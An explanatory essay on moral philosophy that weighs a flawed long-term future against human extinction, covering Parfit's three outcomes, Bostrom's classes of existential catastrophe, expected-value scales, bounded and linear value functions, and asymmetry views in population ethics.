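# Comparing a flawed future with human extinction

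## The choice between a flawed future and no future

A flawed future is one in which intelligent life from Earth survives but achieves much less value than it could have. Extinction is the premature end of that life, including any successors that would have mattered morally. Philosophers who write about the long-term future need to compare the two, because a policy that makes one less likely can make the other more likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government, which might remove the danger that terrorists kill everyone with engineered pathogens, but might also make a degree of authoritarian control permanent. Judging whether this is a good exchange requires some way to measure how bad the flawed future would be compared with no future at all.

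The following pair of outcomes makes the comparison concrete.

In *Half Wasted*, people from Earth or their descendants settle every galaxy they can reach. They run half of this territory as well as anyone could. The other half goes to rulers who squander it, and what happens there is, on balance, neither good nor bad. In *Earth Destroyed*, a disaster in the next century destroys the Earth and everyone on it before anyone has settled elsewhere.

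*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so *Half Wasted* contains ten billion galaxies in an excellent state. Almost anyone would prefer it to *Earth Destroyed*. It is harder to say how much better *Half Wasted* is, which matters because real decisions rarely offer either outcome for certain.

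### When destroying the Earth means extinction

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) rejects the obvious definition of existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. Every species ends at some point, if only because the universe eventually runs down, so the catastrophe must be *premature* extinction. Humans might also evolve into something else or give way to successors of another kind, which need not be a loss if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Nor should the definition depend on whether life remains on Earth, because "Physical location has no intrinsic moral importance." If the planet became uninhabitable while people lived equally good lives on other worlds, Greaves would not necessarily call that an existential catastrophe. She settles on the premature extinction of intelligent,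 sentient life that originated on Earth.

The consequences of the Earth's destruction therefore depend on whether people have already settled elsewhere. If they haven't, it would end humanity. Once they have, it would still kill billions of people and be a horror by any ordinary standard, but most of humanity's future would remain, provided the settlements could support themselves. A research station that relied on supplies from Earth would survive only a few months longer.

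Greaves argues that the end of Earth's civilisation would be a catastrophe even if unrelated aliens flourished in some distant region, because the absolute amount of value lost matters, not its share of some cosmic total. But a virus that killed every human being would leave other animals alive, and one of their lineages might produce another intelligent species in some tens of millions of years. Destroying the whole planet would prevent that too, which makes *Earth Destroyed* an unusually clear case of extinction.

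### Share, quality and duration

*Half Wasted* falls short in the share of resources that people put to good use. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes how this could happen. The first wave of space settlement may claim nearly all the resources that will ever be within reach. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a few of the fastest and greediest settlers may end up with most of them. If instead everyone alive at the time gets an equal share and has little chance to trade, a large part may go to people who have no use for it or who use it to do harm.

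A future can also use all its resources but support lives that are worse than they could be, with everyone moderately content instead of wonderfully happy. How much value is lost depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Totalism holds that an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in all the lives it contains. On this view, the ideal might be an enormous number of people with comparatively modest welfare each, in which case a small population of superb lives would miss almost all the value available. MacAskill notes that the reverse could hold on critical-level views, which count only welfare above some positive threshold and subtract any shortfall below it.

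Then there is duration. A splendid civilisation might last half as long as it could have and then die out. Such a future ends in premature extinction, only later, so *Earth Destroyed* is in a sense the limiting case of a future that is partial in time. (The length of individual lives is a separate matter. A civilisation could last for aeons and consist of very brief lives.)

For a totalist, the three shortfalls are interchangeable. Total welfare is roughly the amount of resources in good use, times the welfare each unit of resources yields per year, times the number of years, so halving any one of these halves the total, and halving all three leaves an eighth. On other views, some shortfalls can matter more than others. Someone who cares most about the highest achievements in science and art may think that ten billion galaxies can produce nearly everything that twenty billion can, yet regard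 an early end as a grave loss because the best work would have come late.

### From Parfit's three outcomes to Bostrom's four classes

The best-known argument about how much would be lost in extinction comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best outcome and the war that kills everyone is the worst. He thinks most people would say the larger gap is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believes the gap between the two wars is "very much greater".

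Parfit's reason is the length of the history at stake. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the billion years were a single day, ten thousand years of civilisation would take up less than a second. If a war leaves survivors, civilisation could still continue for the rest of that time. Parfit names two groups who would agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would point to the vast sum of happiness that would never exist. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would point to what later centuries would have achieved in the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community.

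Deaths alone cannot explain the gap. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity avoids extinction, many of them horribly. But in that case, others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of flourishing lives still to come, and others because humanity itself is worth conserving, as an ancient forest might be. Those who want to conserve humanity can be fairly satisfied if it persists, even in reduced circumstances. For those who count future lives, the value of a flawed future depends on how many lives it contains and how well they go.

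Parfit's argument also relies on the survivors of the 99% war, or at least their descendants, having a good chance of rebuilding. Greaves describes a case in which a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. People would still be alive, but the billion years would contain little of what Parfit's two groups hoped for.

Cases like this led the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), to sort existential catastrophes into four classes, only one of which requires that everyone die. He defined them by their relation to technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity, as in *Earth Destroyed*. In permanent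 stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, as with Greaves's subsistence population. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can later put right, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to hold the whole world permanently in misery. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but then permanently ruins them, for example through a war that wrecks all its settlements.

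*Half Wasted* is closer to flawed realisation than to anything else on the list. But ten billion well-run galaxies are hardly dismal, and whether losing half the possible value counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how one defines the term.

### Measuring value with gambles

Sorting outcomes into classes does not yet tell anyone how to choose between a small risk of extinction and a large risk of a flawed future. The usual tool for that is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. If a policy leads to outcomes with values *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its expected value is

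*p*₁*V*₁ + *p*₂*V*₂ + …

The formula needs probabilities, and Greaves points out that people can disagree about whether these should be an evaluator's own degrees of belief or something more objective. It also needs numbers for the values, and it is not obvious where these could come from.

Forethought's answer is to read the numbers off comparisons between gambles. Future X is twice as good as future Y if an even chance of X or extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain. Give extinction the value 0, and the definition becomes

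*V*(Y) = ½ × *V*(X) + ½ × 0, so that *V*(X) = 2 × *V*(Y).

The same method places any future on a scale from extinction, at 0, to the best feasible future, at 1. Forethought defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future's value is the probability *p* at which it is just as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise.

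Using extinction as zero is a useful convention. Comparisons between gambles leave the zero and unit of the scale open, as with temperature, where 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. If three futures have values 0, 0.5 and 1, multiplying each by 100 and adding 50 turns them into 50, 100 and 150. The ranking of gambles stays the same, but the top future is no longer twice as good as the middle one. The gap between bottom and top is still double the gap between bottom and middle, because the change preserves ratios of differences. Saying that one future is twice as good as another therefore makes sense only relative to some baseline, and extinction is the natural baseline when the question is what survival is worth. Greaves similarly equates the value of humanity's future with what would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

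An outcome valued at zero in this sense can still be harmful. If the disaster in *Earth Destroyed* were slow and agonising, the outcome would fall somewhat below zero. A future in which humanity survives could also fall below zero if it contained enough suffering.

The method works only for moral views that meet certain conditions, which Forethought takes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The view must be able to compare any two prospects, and its rankings must not be circular. Mixing the same third possibility into two prospects, in the same proportion, must not reverse their order. And if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as it. Many people may reject this last condition, called continuity. Anyone who thinks that no risk of extinction, however tiny, is worth taking to improve an already decent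 future has no *p* to report, and so cannot say what fraction of the best future the decent one is worth.

But suppose the conditions hold and value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. *Half Wasted* then has a value of 0.5. *The case for trying to make good futures better* concludes that using only half of space resources optimally loses as much expected value as a 50% chance of extinction, if survival would otherwise guarantee a near-best future.

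Suppose a government must choose between two policies. The cautious policy leads to *Half Wasted* for certain, so its expected value is 0.5. The ambitious policy has a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of *Earth Destroyed*. Its expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is higher despite the 40% chance that everyone dies. The result depends on how much value the badly run half produces. If it produced a fifth of what it could have, instead of nothing, *Half Wasted* would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the two policies would tie. If it produced more than a fifth, the cautious policy would have the higher expected value.

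Many readers will be appalled that the ambitious policy wins. If an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction seems much worse to them than *Half Wasted* for certain, then by definition they value *Half Wasted* at more than 0.5, perhaps at 0.95. The scale allows this, but it means rejecting the assumption that value grows in proportion to resources, so they need to explain why a second ten billion galaxies would add so little value to the first.

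Parfit's question can be put in the same terms. Let peace have the value 1 and the total war 0. Anyone who thinks the larger gap is between the 99% war and the total war gives the 99% war a value above 0.5, and so must prefer that war for certain to an even chance of peace or the death of everyone. Those who think the larger gap is between peace and the 99% war must prefer the gamble, and some of them may want to change their answer when they see this.

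On this scale, the gamble with the higher expected value is the better one to hope for. Moorhouse and MacAskill deny that choosing it must therefore be right, since there may be moral reasons against taking large risks on behalf of other people that don't depend on how good the outcomes are.

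## How much value a badly run future keeps

Whether *Half Wasted* is worth 0.5 or 0.95 depends on the value function, a rule that converts the amount of good in a future into how valuable that future is. Two people can agree on everything that happens in a future and how much good it contains, yet disagree about how much its flaws matter because they use different value functions.

Suppose the best feasible future would contain 10 units of good, but mismanagement loses half of them by leaving resources idle, and nobody suffers as a result. That flawed future contains 5 units of good, and extinction contains none.

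### Linear and bounded value

On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the amount of good, so the flawed future keeps 5/10, or 50%, of the value of the best one. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling however much good there is. A simple bounded function is

*f*(*x*) = *x* / (1 + *x*),

which gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. Here *f*(5) = 5/6 ≈ 0.833 and *f*(10) = 10/11 ≈ 0.909, so the flawed future keeps 0.833/0.909, or about 92%.

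On the bounded view, losing half the good is only as bad as a one-in-twelve chance that everyone dies, instead of an even chance. The ambitious policy from the earlier example has a 40% risk of extinction, so on this view it is much worse than a future that loses half the good.

The figure of 92% depends on the choice of 10 units. With this function, one unit is the amount of good that takes a future halfway to the ceiling, since *f*(1) = ½. If the best feasible future contains *x* units, a future with half as much good keeps

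*f*(*x*/2) / *f*(*x*) = (1 + *x*) / (2 + *x*)

of its value, which gives the following results.

| Good in the best feasible future | Value kept when half the good is lost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 52% |
| 1 unit | 67% |
| 10 units | 92% |
| 100 units | 99% |

A ceiling therefore makes a difference only if civilisation can get near it. In the top row, even the best feasible future would fall far short of the ceiling, so a bounded view gives almost the same result as a linear one. Someone who values *Half Wasted* at 0.95 is in effect treating twenty billion well-run galaxies as 18 units.

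The loss also depends on the shape of the curve. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a family of theories called bounded total utilitarianism, which add up everyone's wellbeing and then apply an increasing function with an upper limit to the sum. Its example is the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens much faster than *x*/(1 + *x*). With that curve, a fall from 10 units to 5 would reduce the value by less than 0.01%.

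One reason to accept a ceiling on value is the St Petersburg paradox. It concerns a game whose prize doubles with every toss of a coin until the coin lands heads. The expected prize is infinite, so anyone who values prizes linearly should pay any finite price to play. With a ceiling, a tiny chance of an enormous prize has only limited value. But a ceiling violates separability, the principle that a choice should not depend on things it cannot affect, because how near the world is to its ceiling may depend on ancient or alien civilisations.

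### The case of common-sense utopia

Forethought uses a case called common-sense utopia to find out how close people intuitively think an ordinary good future would be to the best possible one. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or elsewhere as they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can live almost as they like, provided they don't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science continues safely, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

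In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's forum username) offer a choice between this future for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They report that their intuitions strongly favour the certain utopia.

Refusing this gamble implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1 on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future. Someone who thinks it is worth more than 0.5, which would make it what Forethought calls a mostly-great future, must also refuse a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction. Many people would probably refuse that too, and would still hesitate if the chance of extinction were 20%, which means they value the utopia at somewhere near 0.8.

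The figure is much lower on a linear view. Common-sense utopia takes up one solar system, and about 10²² stars are within reach. If people could make every other system go equally well, the utopia would contain at most one part in 10²² of the good in the best feasible future. Even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be about 10¹⁷ times better than the utopia.

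Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the intuition is mistaken. One of their arguments is that people fail to notice some moral flaws, and the other is that it is hard to construct a plausible value function on which common-sense utopia comes close to the top.

### Flaws that people fail to notice

Most societies since the invention of farming have practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong. Forethought argues that the present is probably no different. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and their suffering may cancel out most of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries. People who care little about animals usually object to something else on a similar scale: a devout believer sees a world that mostly follows the wrong faith, an opponent of abortion sees more than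 70 million abortions a year, and a cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of preventable diseases.

The list shows that a society can seem acceptable to those who live in it and still be a moral disaster by standards many thoughtful people hold. It can't show that the world has lost most of its potential value, because the people who hold those standards disagree with one another.

A future of material abundance could still go badly wrong. People might create digital minds and own them as property, which could be a grave wrong even if the minds enjoyed their work. Or they might give these minds the vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. They might also fill the universe with beings who feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. If only conscious experience matters, that would be an excellent outcome,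 and a future of rich and varied lives would be wasteful by comparison.

A mistake about time could lose just as much value. If people in 2100 wrongly discounted welfare by 2% for every year of delay, they would accept a benefit in 2101 in exchange for a loss half as large in every year from 2300 until civilisation ended.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that utopias look closer than they are for a psychological reason. People tend to think their lives would be nearly ideal if only they had some particular thing, then get it and find a good deal still missing. Anyone who grew used to living in common-sense utopia might likewise come to see how much better things could be. (The comparison has limits, as they admit, because the inhabitants might never feel that anything was missing. Few people today regret that the world's population isn't larger.)

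### Value as a product of factors

The argument requires that a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future, because even a long list of flaws would matter little if each took away only a little value. Forethought offers a model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is scored between 0 and 1, so a score near 0 on any one of them brings the total value near 0.

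A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average score of 0.78, but the product of the scores is only 0.021. If people raised the lowest score from 0.03 to 0.9, the product would rise to about 0.64, thirty times as much.

In the general version there are *N* factors, and each takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 for any *N*, but their expected product is (½)ᴺ, which shrinks quickly as *N* grows. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03. A future in the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48, while one in the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, or 7% as much. Fewer than two futures in a hundred have at least half the value of the one in the 99.9th percentile.

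Some things people care about seem to work like this. A person with good relationships, money and satisfying work who suffers from severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the average person than to someone for whom everything is going well. But it is unclear whether the value of a whole civilisation works the same way. If the factors can partly make up for one another, a weighted average may be a better model than a product, and the six scores above would describe a good future with one serious defect. The product model also has no values below zero, so it cannot represent a future whose flaws do active harm.

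The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. If they always rose and fell together, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times the figure for independent factors, even though no factor would be higher on average. Moorhouse makes the general point himself in a comment on the summary. The factors might go together because a society that reasons carefully about the welfare of digital minds may reason carefully about most other things.

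Carl Shulman, a researcher commenting on MacAskill and finm's summary, raised a different problem. If value is so fragile that a future normally achieves one ten-billionth of its potential, fixing one factor might multiply this by ten and still leave the future at a billionth. He argued that far more value is at stake in worlds where things would go right by themselves unless some disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, prevented it. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. Shulman would be right if there were a hundred, but with five, people could make a large difference, particularly in a world that had already got the other four right.

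### Fussy and easygoing views

The second argument doesn't rely on any particular list of flaws. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of likely futures are mostly great according to it, and fussy if very few are, perhaps fewer than 1%. These are futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. Someone with a fussy view can therefore still be optimistic, because people might try harder than that to bring about a mostly great future.

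On linear views, a mostly-great future must use most of the galaxies within reach. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one twenty-billionth of the value available. *Half Wasted* uses exactly half the galaxies well, which puts it on the border of the mostly-great futures. It would fall below that border if its well-run half were any less than ideal.

Bounded views look more promising as a defence of common-sense utopia, but Forethought argues that most of them are fussy too. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and there are many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is close to a straight line over such a short stretch. To avoid being fussy, a bounded view must therefore apply the ceiling to the difference humanity makes, and the ceiling must be low enough for humanity to approach.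 The view must also subtract harms from goods before applying the ceiling, since otherwise even a tiny proportion of harm could spoil a vast, flourishing civilisation.

Only a narrow class of views remains after this elimination, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think these views have serious problems of their own. For example, a view that caps the difference humanity makes can rank one prospect above another even though the second gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value.

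The argument by elimination may persuade fewer people than intended. Only a few kinds of bounded view are easygoing, but this is little evidence of how likely those views are to be true, because one can always list more kinds of view to reject. Someone who is quite sure that common-sense utopia is better than a 10% chance of something greater can treat that judgment as evidence for whichever value function fits it. The objections to particular easygoing views carry more weight than the number of such views, and a defender of common-sense utopia has to answer those objections or accept their implications.

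One reader of the summary, using the name OscarD, tried to construct a better easygoing view. In this view, the value of the world is average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that flattens out as the population grows. MacAskill pointed out that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a view of this type, which philosophers call a variable-value view.

The proposal distinguishes losses of population from losses of average welfare, which totalists treat as interchangeable. Suppose the flattening function is *n*/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the population in suitable units, and the best future has *n* = 10. Halving the population keeps 92% of the value, as before. Halving average welfare keeps only 50%, because value is still proportional to average welfare. The loss in *Half Wasted* then depends on what the wasteful rulers do with their ten billion galaxies. If they leave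 them empty, the loss is 8%. If they fill them with people whose lives are neither good nor bad, average welfare halves and the loss is 50%.

MacAskill objected that the view differs from a linear view in practice only if it ignores populations beyond humanity's reach, and that even then it violates separability. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses and said they were part of why he leans towards totalism.

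MacAskill has since proposed his own bounded view, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). It measures a world partly by how much of the range of possible experience its inhabitants cover. That range is finite, so achievable value has a ceiling. Lives very similar to existing ones add less and less, but they still add something. According to *the saturation view some responses*, two identical blissful lives are a good deal better than one. Whether *Half Wasted* is a large loss on this view depends on whether ten billion galaxies have room for nearly as much variety as twenty billion. Common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion people of a familiar kind, might cover only a small part of the range.

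### How far the best use of resources exceeds the rest

Linear views are fussy partly because of scale and partly because the best way to use a galaxy may produce far more value than the ways people are likely to choose. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this second claim Extremity of the Best, and uses the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be a physical system that produces as much pleasure as possible per joule of energy.

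The precise version of the claim compares two averages over the ways people or their successors are likely to use resources. The first average covers uses that do some good but fall well short of the best, and the second covers uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one. The claim is true if the first average is less than a thousandth of the second.

Suppose the ratio is a thousand. On a linear view, a civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy with ordinary good lives would achieve 0.001 of the value of the best feasible future. One that wasted 99% of the galaxies and used the remaining 1% to produce valorium would achieve 0.01, ten times as much. *Half Wasted* keeps half the value only if its well-run half produces valorium. If the people there live ordinary good lives instead, it keeps 0.0005. On a bounded view, the loss could be smaller, since enough galaxies of ordinary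 good lives might get close to the upper limit on value.

The evidence for such extreme differences comes mainly from reports of exceptional experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said much the same about the seconds of bliss that accompanied his epilepsy. In a survey that *Beyond Existential Risk* cites, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. This suggests that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest. But a factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a thousand, and Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt that Russell or Dostoevsky would have made the exchange.

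Evidence against the claim comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. According to the Weber–Fechner law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of a light's intensity adds roughly the same amount of perceived brightness. The law holds approximately for light, sound and weight, and some evidence suggests that it holds for pleasant feelings too. If so, each extra unit of resources put into a pleasure adds less pleasure than the one before.

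The two findings can both be true if the logarithmic law holds within each kind of experience while the kinds differ enormously in value. For example, holding one's newborn child could be vastly better than eating ice cream, even though holding twins isn't twice as good as holding one baby.

People's choices between experiences again suggest the opposite. Suppose one option is ten years in which every moment is as good as the best moments of your life. The other is three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by the rest of the ten years at a level neither good nor bad. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so the second option would be better if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as the best human ones, but few people think it is the better choice.

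Human preferences may be a poor guide here, however, because people did not evolve to be as happy as possible. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, by being killed, but can hardly gain as much in the same time. This may be why intense pain is so much easier to produce in humans than intense joy. Other minds might be capable of joys as extreme as the worst human pains.

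All this evidence also depends on the assumption that pleasure is what matters. If wellbeing includes the appreciation of beauty, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest appreciation of the most beautiful thing possible would be a thousand times better than the ordinary enjoyment of a sunset. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends agnosticism about the whole claim.

That verdict is more cautious than the one MacAskill reached with Moorhouse the year before, when they thought it likely that a few uses of resources would be far better than the rest. The verdicts differ partly because MacAskill and Moorhouse had less to show, since a linear view counts as fussy if few likely uses are even half as good as the best. But they also appealed to the immense number of things future beings could do with matter and energy, nearly all of which would be worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns against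 relying on this. Almost every possible arrangement of metal and rubber fails to be a car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. The argument should rest on what people will probably do with the galaxies, and some of them will be trying to do something good.

### Averaging over views

Someone who finds the linear and bounded views of value equally plausible might average them. In the example with 10 units, the flawed future keeps 50% of the value on the linear view and 92% on the bounded view, for an average of about 71%. Forethought does a similar calculation for common-sense utopia, using one linear view that values it at 0.0001 (an illustrative and generous figure) and two bounded views that value it at 0.8. The average is 0.533, so the utopia just qualifies as mostly great.

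The method assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is arbitrary. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future must have a value of 1 on every view, this discovery would have cut the value of any fixed benefit, such as saving a city, to less than a billionth of what it was on a linear view. On a view with a low ceiling, the benefit's value would hardly have changed. The discovery would therefore have removed almost all the influence of linear views over everyday decisions.

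Another method is to assume that a small amount of good in an otherwise empty world has the same value on both views. The functions *x* and *x*/(1 + *x*) are nearly identical when *x* is close to zero, so one can average them without rescaling. The best future, with 10 units, is then worth (10 + 0.909)/2 ≈ 5.45, and the flawed one (5 + 0.833)/2 ≈ 2.92. The flawed future now keeps only 53% of the best future's value, because the linear view's values are much larger and dominate the average. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that the more plausible methods generally shift the result in this direction when all the options are better than extinction, although they don't want to draw strong conclusions from such difficult comparisons.

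### A small fraction of a very large amount

A world with a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best feasible future could still be far better than anything people have known so far, and everything good in it would be real. Numbers such as 0.0001 can make a future sound almost worthless. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes this as a "missing mood" in the way he and MacAskill present the subject. MacAskill similarly says that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures within reach.

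This answers the complaint that linear views treat a wonderful world as if it were empty, but it doesn't answer the objection behind the original gamble. On a linear view, a world with a value of 0.00001, however much joy it contains, is still less valuable than a gamble with a one-in-50,000 chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. People who find that unacceptable can give up the linear view, or they can keep it and deny that it is permissible to risk everyone's life on the gamble, even though it is better.

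Another reader in the same thread accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but doubted that people should aim at them. He compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters. He argued that the ship will probably never reach the ideal island, so its crew would do better to improve the ship and look for a region that is very good and easy to stay in.

On a linear view, whether to improve the future steadily or aim for the best feasible one depends on the probabilities. Suppose the best feasible future has a value of 1, and steady improvement would double the value of the future from 0.00001 to 0.00002. Raising the chance of the best feasible future by one in ten thousand would add about 0.0001, ten times as much, even though the attempt would almost certainly fail. Steady improvement is the better policy if nobody can raise that chance by anywhere near that much,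 or if it also makes the best feasible future more likely.

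## When survival may be no better than extinction

The badly run half of *Half Wasted* produces neither good nor harm. Suppose its rulers fill it with misery instead, while the well-run half still yields 5 units of good. If goods and harms add up, the future is worth 5 − *h*, where *h* is the harm in the badly run half. Extinction is worth 0, so any harm above 5 units makes survival worse than extinction.

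A small harmful region can cancel out the good done elsewhere. If a badly run galaxy does *k* times as much harm as a well-run galaxy does good, the total value is zero when the badly run share is 1/(1 + *k*). That share is half of all galaxies when *k* is 1, a tenth when *k* is 9, and a hundredth when *k* is 99.

This arithmetic assumes that it is a loss when happy people never come to exist, and that one person's happiness can make up for another's misery. Many philosophers reject one of these assumptions and so draw the line between good and bad futures elsewhere.

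### Deaths, and lives that never begin

Extinction kills everyone alive at the time and prevents the lives of everyone who would have come after them. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is more like saving the 8 billion people alive today or the 625 quadrillion who, by one estimate, could ever be born, which is nearly 80 million times as many.

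*Earth Destroyed* involves both the deaths of everyone now alive and the loss of future generations. In *Last Generation*, everyone now alive freely decides to have no children and lives comfortably to old age, after which nobody remains. A totalist considers the two almost equally bad because the same future is lost in both. Someone who cares only about people who already exist will see *Earth Destroyed* as the worst massacre in history and *Last Generation* as perhaps no loss at all.

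That second judgment fits a person-affecting view, on which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, since people who never exist miss nothing. Contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, contains a similar idea. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, cite T. M. Scanlon's restriction that only individuals' own reasons for objecting to a principle matter. The eight billion victims of *Earth Destroyed* would have the strongest possible objection, but it is much less clear that anyone could object on behalf of people who will never be born.

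On a person-affecting view, survival is usually far better than *Earth Destroyed*, even if the future is deeply flawed, because people now alive get to live out their lives. But the view gives little basis for judging the flaws. The philosopher Toby Handfield notes in *A good exit* that after about a hundred years, any policy decision will probably have led to entirely different people being born. *Half Wasted* and the best feasible future would then share no later inhabitants, so neither would be better than the other for any of those people. A future of torment would be no worse either, unless a person can be better off never existing. This is hard to believe, and many who like how the view treats happy lives want an exception for miserable ones.

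### The asymmetry between happy and miserable lives

The procreation asymmetry is the view that adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. It matches how most people think about having children. A couple who know their child would suffer terribly have a strong reason not to conceive, but a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by choosing not to.

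The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that this makes extinction desirable. A few of the billions of people still to come will be miserable. Their misery counts against creating them, but the happiness of the others doesn't count in favor of creating those others. Mogensen replies that Holtug's argument also assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. Defenders of the asymmetry have good reason to reject that assumption, as the following worlds show. The numbers are lifetime welfare.

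| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 2 adds two lives worth living to World 1, so according to the asymmetry it is not worse. World 3 has the same people as World 2 and seems better, because Csaba gains 4 while Beom-seok loses only 2. If World 3 were worse than World 1, World 2 would be too, which the asymmetry rules out. So World 3 is not worse than World 1, although it adds one miserable life and one life that is supposed to be neutral. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it cancels out bad things.

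The neutrality of adding people can also cancel out good things. Suppose Afryea would have a welfare of 5 if she lived alone, and 6 in a world where Beom-seok also exists with a welfare of 1. The second world seems better, since Afryea gains and adding Beom-seok is neutral. But a third world, in which both have 5, is better than the second because it has more welfare, shared equally. By the asymmetry, the third is not better than Afryea living alone, so the second can't be better either. Afryea's extra unit of welfare could come from the years she gains because a disaster never happened. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore struggle to say that survival is better than *Earth Destroyed* all things considered, even though *Earth Destroyed* kills everyone.

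Defenders of the asymmetry must explain why happiness should count in this lopsided way. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) proposes that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. Similarly, you have a reason to keep any promise you make, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. The blog post *Against conditional beneficence* objects that Frick runs together two ideas, that a reason concerns particular individuals and that it applies only if they exist. If a reason can concern particular individuals without depending on their existence, one can care about people for their own sake and still have a reason to create them.

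David Benatar, the best-known defender of the view that people should stop having children, goes further than the asymmetry and argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He holds that an absent pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy its absence, but an absent pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. Mogensen finds the same gap here as in Holtug's argument. Benatar accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain, with wellbeing of 1 in youth and 1 in old age, for example, would be no worse than never existing. A life with wellbeing of 5 in youth and −1 in old age contains some pain but seems better than the first life, so it can't be worse than never existing either.

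### Sums, thresholds and averages

Totalists avoid greedy neutrality because they think every life worth living adds to the total, however many people already exist. For them, survival is better than extinction whenever future happiness exceeds future misery. The main objection is that totalism implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. As *Population Ethics*, a chapter in an online textbook, points out, almost everyone accepts some exchange of quality for quantity, since our world seems better than one with a single, slightly happier inhabitant. But totalism sets no limit on this exchange. It implies that an immense future of uniformly drab lives would be far better than extinction, and could be better than a smaller future of superb ones.

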